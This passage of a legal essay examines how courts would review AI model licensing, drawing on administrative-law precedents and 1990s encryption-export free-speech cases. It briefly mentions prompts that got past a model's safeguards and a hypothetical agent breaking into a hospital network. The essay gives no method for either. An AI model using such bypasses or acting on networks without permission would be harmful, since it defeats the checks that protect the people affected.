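An agency can fail this test by ignoring an obvious alternative, as happened in *State Farm*. Federal regulators had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, then canceled the requirement in 1981. They expected manufacturers to install belts that owners could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court set the cancellation aside because the agency had never considered requiring airbags. An AI agency could make the same mistake by rejecting a model with weak safeguards without considering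 a license that required stronger ones.

Judges are most reluctant to overturn an agency's technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would release no radiation into the environment. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption because the commission had considered and disclosed how uncertain it was, and was making predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

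*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) shows that this caution has outlasted *Chevron*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, but the appeals court in Washington found that the environmental study said too little about extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed, and Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion made the same distinction as *Loper Bright*. Judges interpret statutes independently, but they must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how detailed a study should be and how far ahead it should look. Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* treats the e-cigarette decision as further evidence that deference to agency judgment survives.

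These cases would help an AI agency defend a claim that a model's success on simulated attacks predicts that it would help real attackers. A developer could reply that *Seven County* concerned a law that only requires agencies to study environmental effects, while a license decides whether a product can be sold. It could also cite *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), which Wildermuth lists among the signs of the Court's skepticism toward agencies. In that case, five justices paused a major air pollution plan because the agency had not adequately answered an objection raised in the public comments. Courts defer to judgments that an agency has explained, so a scientifically sound refusal can still be overturned if the refusal letter leaves out a step in the reasoning.

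### The developer attacks a refusal

When the developer with the 3 × 10^26 model applied for a license, the agency's guidance described a set of simulated attacks and set a limit of 30% on the share a model could complete. The developer's model completed 24%. Four months later the agency switched to a version that was harder to game, in which models may use ordinary hacking tools and try each attack several times. The model completed 35%, and the Secretary refused the license. The licensing law has a review clause like the tobacco law's.

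The developer has standing because the refusal keeps its product off the market. It has 30 days to file, in either the D.C. Circuit or its home circuit. After *R. J. Reynolds*, it could probably also reach the Fifth Circuit by filing jointly with a Texas customer. *NicQuid* makes that court attractive.

The judges would consider only the record the agency had when it decided. In *Wages*, the Supreme Court declined to rely on a survey of teenage vaping published after the companies applied. So if the developer wants to show, as Anthropic did after the June export order, that other companies' models can mount the same attacks, it must give the agency that evidence before the refusal.

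The developer's claim that the agency changed position is stronger than the vaping companies' was, because this agency named a test and a passing score. The government would still win on this point if the refusal letter acknowledged the switch and gave a good reason for it, such as signs that developers had trained their models on the old attacks. Government lawyers could not add the reason later. The developer would argue that it had been building safeguards around the old test for months, but the Court has looked for much deeper reliance, such as an industry relying on a policy for decades.

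The developer could also use *NicQuid* to argue that the new test was a rule adopted without public comment. The argument is strong if the agency automatically applied the 30% limit to everyone, but weaker if the letter discussed this model's particular risks and safeguards.

The developer's best argument might be that the agency ignored the developer's safeguards. If the developer had offered to verify customers' identities and block suspicious requests, as the guidance suggested, and the agency never assessed those measures, the agency would have repeated the FDA's mistake of not assessing the marketing plans. The agency could argue that the error was harmless because no safeguard had ever been enough to get a model with such a score licensed, but after *Wages* it is unclear whether that defense works.

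Challenging the science would be the developer's least promising argument. The developer might argue that giving testers several attempts exaggerates the danger, since a real attacker may get only one. Under *Baltimore Gas*, judges would probably accept that choice if the agency had acknowledged the uncertainty. They would be more receptive to proof of a factual error, such as testers having used the wrong version of the model.

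A developer that wins in court would probably get a new decision from the agency, as the companies in *NicQuid* did, rather than a license. Early in the *Wages* litigation, a Fifth Circuit panel suspended the FDA's refusals while the case went on. That could help companies whose products were already in stores, but a similar order would not help the developer of an unreleased model.

The developer should therefore ask the court for a fast ruling and a deadline for the agency's new decision. A court can order an agency to make a decision it has unlawfully delayed, but under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) it cannot dictate the result.

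### A rival or safety group attacks an approval

Now suppose the Secretary approves the model under the old test. A rival complains that it had to pass the new test, and a safety group complains that the agency never checked how easily users could remove the safeguards.

Opponents of a license would first need a law that lets them sue. The tobacco law's review clause covers refusals but not approvals. If Congress copied that clause, opponents would have to bring an ordinary Administrative Procedure Act suit in a federal trial court. They would have six years to sue, and under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that period starts when the challenger is harmed. In that case, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 could challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. A rival founded years after an approval might claim the same extra time, so the developer could never be sure that its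 license was safe.

A clause like the one for nuclear licenses would give the developer certainty after 60 days, but opponents could sue only if they had first joined the licensing case. The commission announced Interim Storage Partners' application in the Federal Register, whereas AI developers may want to keep an unreleased model secret. Outsiders cannot ask to join a case they have not heard of, and if they cannot see the test results, they would struggle to show a genuine dispute about them. A group that the agency turned away should immediately challenge both that decision and the agency's rules on who may join. Fasken did not challenge the rules in its first suit, and by its second it was too late.

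Opponents must also show the concrete injury that Article III requires. The rival can point to lost customers. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the Supreme Court let a radio station challenge a competitor's license. The station's lost income was not itself a reason to refuse the license, but it allowed the station to argue that the agency had broken the law in other ways. An AI company could similarly rely on lost sales to sue and then argue about safety.

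The safety group would have much more trouble establishing standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion challenged the FDA's decision to loosen its rules on the drug mifepristone. The Court unanimously held that they lacked standing. None of them had to prescribe the drug, and an organization cannot create an injury by spending money to oppose a policy.

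The group would do better if one of its members faced a specific danger, such as a rural hospital whose software the model could be used to attack. The appeals court in Washington has sometimes accepted an increased risk as an injury. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an expert estimated that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop skin cancer because of a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for cyberattacks that one AI model would enable, particularly if similar models are already available.

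On the merits, courts would defer to the agency's decision to grant a license just as they would to a refusal. An argument that the test was too easy would probably fail because courts would see it as a disagreement about science. Opponents would have a better chance if they challenged a gap in the agency's reasoning. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights and the agency never considered that users could then remove the safeguards, it ignored an important part of the problem, as the car regulators did. The rival could also argue that the agency had treated similar applicants differently without explanation.

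A court that agreed could vacate the approval, which would suspend the license for every customer. *Trump v. CASA* limited injunctions that reach beyond the people suing, but Hickman and colleagues point out that the Court expressly left open the APA's power to set aside agency action. Judges in Washington also sometimes leave a flawed decision in force while the agency repairs it. Under *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), they weigh how serious the error is against the disruption that vacating the decision would cause. The approval of a model that thousands of businesses already used would be a good candidate for this milder remedy.

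A challenge to a license could come too late if the developer publishes the model's weights on the day it gets the license, because a later ruling cannot retrieve them. Opponents would need an emergency order within days, and would have to show that they were likely to win, that they would suffer irreparable harm, and that the public interest favored a delay.

### Drafting choices for Congress

Congress could prevent much of this litigation by writing the answers into the licensing law.

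The statute should say what happens when a test changes. It could require the agency to judge each application by the method and passing score in force on the day the developer applied, unless the Secretary finds in writing that the old test misses a particular danger. A lawsuit would then be about that finding, rather than about whether the agency had changed its position. The drawback is that developers would rush to apply before a stricter test took effect. The agency should also adopt the method and score after public comment, except in emergencies, so that nobody can sue on the basis of *NicQuid*.

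The licensing law should say what happens when the agency misses a deadline. The tobacco law requires a decision within 180 days, yet the FDA took three years to refuse Reynolds and more than three and a half to refuse NicQuid. Automatic approval after a missed deadline could release a dangerous model. Automatic refusal would give the developer something to challenge, but no reasons for a judge to review. A better rule would let the developer go to court the day after the deadline and require the judges to order a decision within, say, two weeks.

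If Congress sent every case to the federal appeals court in Washington, there would be no more disputes over where to file. Before *Wages*, the Fifth Circuit had disagreed with other appeals courts about the same FDA refusals, so a company's prospects depended partly on where it could file. The review clause should cover approvals as well as refusals, set one short deadline for both, and state who may sue. The drawback is that a mistake by the Washington court would apply nationwide until the Supreme Court corrected it.

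An AI licensing law needs rules for classified evidence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the government show such evidence to a judge without showing it to the other side. An AI law could do the same but also require the agency to send the developer an unclassified summary of the test. The time to sue should start when the developer receives the summary. For approvals, the agency could publish a shorter version before the license takes effect, so that a rival or safety group knows enough to object while the weights are still private.

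## Encryption export licenses and the free-speech objection

Even if the developer in the running example lost every argument about evidence and procedure, it could still claim that the First Amendment forbids the licensing system itself. Federal courts considered that claim in the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it.

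### Licenses to publish encryption software

When Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle, US export law treated strong encryption software as a munition. He wanted to publish Snuffle as an academic paper, as two programs in C, and as English instructions that restated the programs almost word for word. State Department officials told him he needed a license for all three. They exempted the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

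President Clinton moved export licensing for nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department in December 1996, but the new rules were not much looser. The Ninth Circuit describes them in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Posting a program on the internet counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. The same code needed a license on a floppy disk but not in a printed book. Officials judged whether each export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

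### What the courts decided about code

In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that source code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that only object code does that, and that programmers write source code partly for other people to read. She also rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove the protection speech would otherwise have. The panel did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code.

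Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought source code was mainly a tool, because most people who download an encryption program want to hide their messages and cannot read the code. He accepted that Bernstein might have a claim about his own academic work, but did not think he could overturn the whole licensing system.

Later in 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The opinion is therefore not binding, though courts may still find its reasoning persuasive. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department changed its rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code without prior approval if they told the department where to find it. The larger group never ruled.

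The change also cut short the case of Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs to show his students how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court also said judges should consider what code does when deciding whether the government has justified a restriction. Under the "intermediate scrutiny" it described, the government must show that its interest is important, that the harm is real, and that the rule will reduce the harm "in a direct and material way". The court sent the case back for the trial judge to examine the new rules.

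In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, which unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued under a 1998 copyright law that bans such tools. The court reasoned that the law targeted what DeCSS did to a DVD, not any idea it conveyed. Unlike in *Bernstein*, however, no official had discretion to decide who could publish, because Congress had written the ban and a judge had applied it. The *Bernstein* panel had objected mainly to that discretion.

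### Prior restraint and the *Freedman* safeguards

Courts distrust prior restraints because speakers may censor themselves to please the licensing official, and because an official who withholds permission can hide the real reason. Mark and Scher distinguish "classic" prior restraints, in which the government forbids publishing particular information, from "administrative" ones, in which a speaker needs a permit. Courts almost always reject classic restraints. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), Justice Stewart would have allowed one only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

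Administrative restraints on speech can be constitutional if they follow the right procedure. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore theater owner had shown a film, *Revenge at Daybreak*, without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that it would have licensed the film but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the censors had no deadline and an exhibitor who lost had to sue while the film stayed off the screen. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the film's distributor waited six months to win.

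*Freedman* and later cases require four things of a system that licenses speech:

- **Clear standards.** In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court struck down a city law that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks by saying only that they were not in the public interest.
- **A prompt decision.** The official must grant the license or go to court within a short, fixed period.
- **Quick judicial review.** A judge must rule soon, and any restraint before the ruling must be as short as possible.
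- **The burden on the government.** The censor must start the lawsuit and prove that the law does not protect the speech.

Not every permit system needs all four safeguards. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), three justices would have excused a city from having to go to court when it denied a license to a sexually oriented business, because an applicant with a whole business at stake would sue anyway. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a unanimous Court held that a permit system for park events did not need the *Freedman* procedure because permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The city still needed adequate standards and effective court review.

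### Publishing model weights

A developer may want to post its model's weights for anyone to download. Mark and Scher argue that weights are not speech because nobody reads or discusses trillions of numbers one at a time. The numbers determine what a machine calculates. They compare weights to object code, which they think the Ninth Circuit refused to protect as speech. The panel left that question open, so the comparison helps the government less than they suggest.

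The developer would start with *Junger*, which compared source code to a musical score that most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Few people can read weights directly, but researchers exchange them because no written description conveys a trained model as exactly. The developer could add that its staff made expressive choices during training. Barthold makes that argument in *AI + 1A* (2026) about the selection of training data, the goals set for a model and the design of its guardrails. The argument is too broad on its own, since car designers also make expressive choices and the government can still keep an unsafe car off the road.

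A judge might not need to settle the question. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that a law burdened speech, and upheld it. The law barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress's concern about China collecting data on 170 million American users was unrelated to the content of the videos. They also gave weight to the government's predictions about national security.

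A court could similarly assume that posting weights is speech, then ask whether the license targets what the model can do. *Corley* is a good precedent for the government, because a model that breaks into computers resembles a program that unlocks DVDs. Publication also cannot be undone, which gives the government an unusually strong interest in acting beforehand. The developer's best reply would be to challenge the evidence that refusing the license would reduce the harm in the "direct and material way" that intermediate scrutiny requires. That evidence might fall short if another company had already published an equally dangerous model.

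### Offering access to a hosted model

When the developer keeps the weights and sells access, a customer sends a prompt and receives an answer. The answer usually looks like speech, so the argument for free-speech protection is stronger than for weights, but so is the argument for treating the product as a service.

The customer's rights matter most. The Supreme Court has long protected the right to receive information, including foreign propaganda whose authors have no First Amendment rights. At a September 2026 panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, Barthold compared a language model to a video camera, a tool people use to speak and learn, and said that a state cannot censor a newspaper by taxing its ink and paper. The digital-rights group EFF adds that a user's own instructions shape a chatbot's output. These arguments let a developer defend its customers' rights without claiming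 that the model has rights of its own.

The developer would also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that choosing and arranging posts for a feed is expressive, and that a state may not interfere merely to produce a better balance of views. Justice Barrett, concurring, doubted that the same protection applies if a company hands the choice to an AI tool, because a human might then have made no expressive decision about a given post.

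Judge Anne Conway relied on her doubts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), according to the Steven Weisburd Research Portal's *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*. Megan Garcia had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Conway wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). But she let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* describes her refusal to call the output speech as limited to that stage of the case. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal. A Georgia state court has suggested that chatbot output can be expressive, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots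 Protected by the First Amendment?*.

Rulings from 2026 have not settled the matter. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports that a federal court in San Jose held in August that the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend speech. The article strongly criticizes this distinction. If other courts applied the distinction to AI, a developer's filters might get more protection than its model's suggestions.

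xAI has challenged a Minnesota law that bars companies from letting users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. A trial judge refused to block the law in September because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes, so it reveals little about whether AI images are speech. OpenAI is also raising a free-speech defense in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

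The government's case is stronger when a model acts instead of answering. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network does so by sending text commands, but that doesn't make the break-in speech, any more than typing a stolen alarm code makes a burglary speech. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the same panel that users plainly have speech interests in chatbots, but she called it an open question how the First Amendment applies to an agent that buys the wrong airline ticket. Since the same product both explains and acts, a court would probably ask which ability the license targets.

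### Publishing research about a model

A license to publish research would face the most serious challenge. Even the State Department gave up its claim over Bernstein's paper, and the *Bernstein* panel had "no doubt" that requiring mathematicians to get a license before publishing equations would raise prior restraint concerns. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat classifying private AI research as a classic prior restraint, although they think commercial research may get less protection than academic work.

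Those who still consider classification workable point to the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Courts have rarely tested that system against private speakers. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. To block a paper on AI training even temporarily, the government would have to show that publication threatened immediate and irreparable harm. Most such papers describe methods that might matter years later, after much more work by others.

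Some publications are closer to tools. The prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards were ordinary text, but anyone could have pasted them into the model to do the same, much as anyone could use DeCSS to defeat the lock on a DVD. Under *Corley*, Congress might be able to ban posting a working bypass. A paper that explained the weakness without the prompts would be ordinary scientific speech. The AAUP, which represents professors, made a similar distinction in Junger's case when it argued that code is most clearly protected in scholarly communication.

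### Safeguards for a licensing statute

The June export order would have fared poorly under *Freedman* because, like the encryption rules, it gave officials no published criteria and no deadline, and export law left little room for review. An informal White House request has even fewer safeguards. Congress could provide stronger ones, and it should write separate procedures for model weights, hosted access and research.

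Research should need no license, and the statute could say that nobody needs permission to publish a description, analysis or test of a model. The government could still protect its classified test results through secrecy agreements with the people who see them. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review.

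For weights and hosted access, Congress should assume that a court might require the full *Freedman* procedure. The Secretary would have perhaps 30 days either to issue the license or to ask a federal judge to block the release. The release would stay blocked during that time. After that, only the judge could keep it blocked, and only for a short fixed period. If the Secretary needed longer, the government could ask the judge for more time and explain why. The *Freedman* Court also suggested letting exhibitors submit films well before their opening dates. A developer could similarly submit a nearly finished model while still testing the product.

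Putting the burden of proof on the government would change the system more than the deadlines would. A judge would make the government prove its case in an adversarial hearing instead of reviewing the Secretary's refusal with deference. The government would also find it harder to use classified tests, which is another reason to let the developer's cleared experts see them.

Congress might reasonably require the government to go to court only when it denies a license to release model weights. A company denied a license to sell a hosted model has billions of dollars at stake and will sue on its own, as the three justices in *FW/PBS* reasoned about business licenses. A university laboratory that wants to give away a modified model has no sales at stake and may give up.

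### Standards for capabilities and standards for content

A licensing law might let the agency refuse a license if a model completes more than 30% of a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, or if its answers are "misleading" or "extremist". The first ground concerns what the model can do to a computer, so the government can rely on *TikTok* and *Corley* to argue for intermediate scrutiny. It also gives officials little room to punish a company for its politics. The second would require officials to judge ideas, so a court would apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The court could also cite *Moody* against any attempt to correct the balance of a model's opinions.

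The capability standard would also make it harder to strike down the whole law. Under *Moody*, a challenger to an entire statute must compare its lawful and unlawful applications, and a law aimed at systems that break into networks has many lawful ones. But this protection weakens if officials have wide discretion, because the *Lakewood* line of cases allows a challenge to the whole licensing system on that ground alone.

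Some dangerous capabilities cause harm only through what a reader learns, such as how to grow a pathogen. A developer would argue that testing a model's explanations regulates content. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government's best precedent, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even though it accepted that the ban regulated speech because of its content. The government had to meet a more demanding standard than intermediate scrutiny and won partly because the justices respected its judgment on national security. A statute should therefore limit such tests to detailed, usable help with mass-casualty weapons and exclude general science and political discussion.

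License conditions need the same care. If the agency dictated which questions a model must refuse, it would be writing part of the model's speech. It could instead require the developer to bring the test score below the limit and let the developer choose how, whether by changing the model, filtering requests or checking customers' identities.
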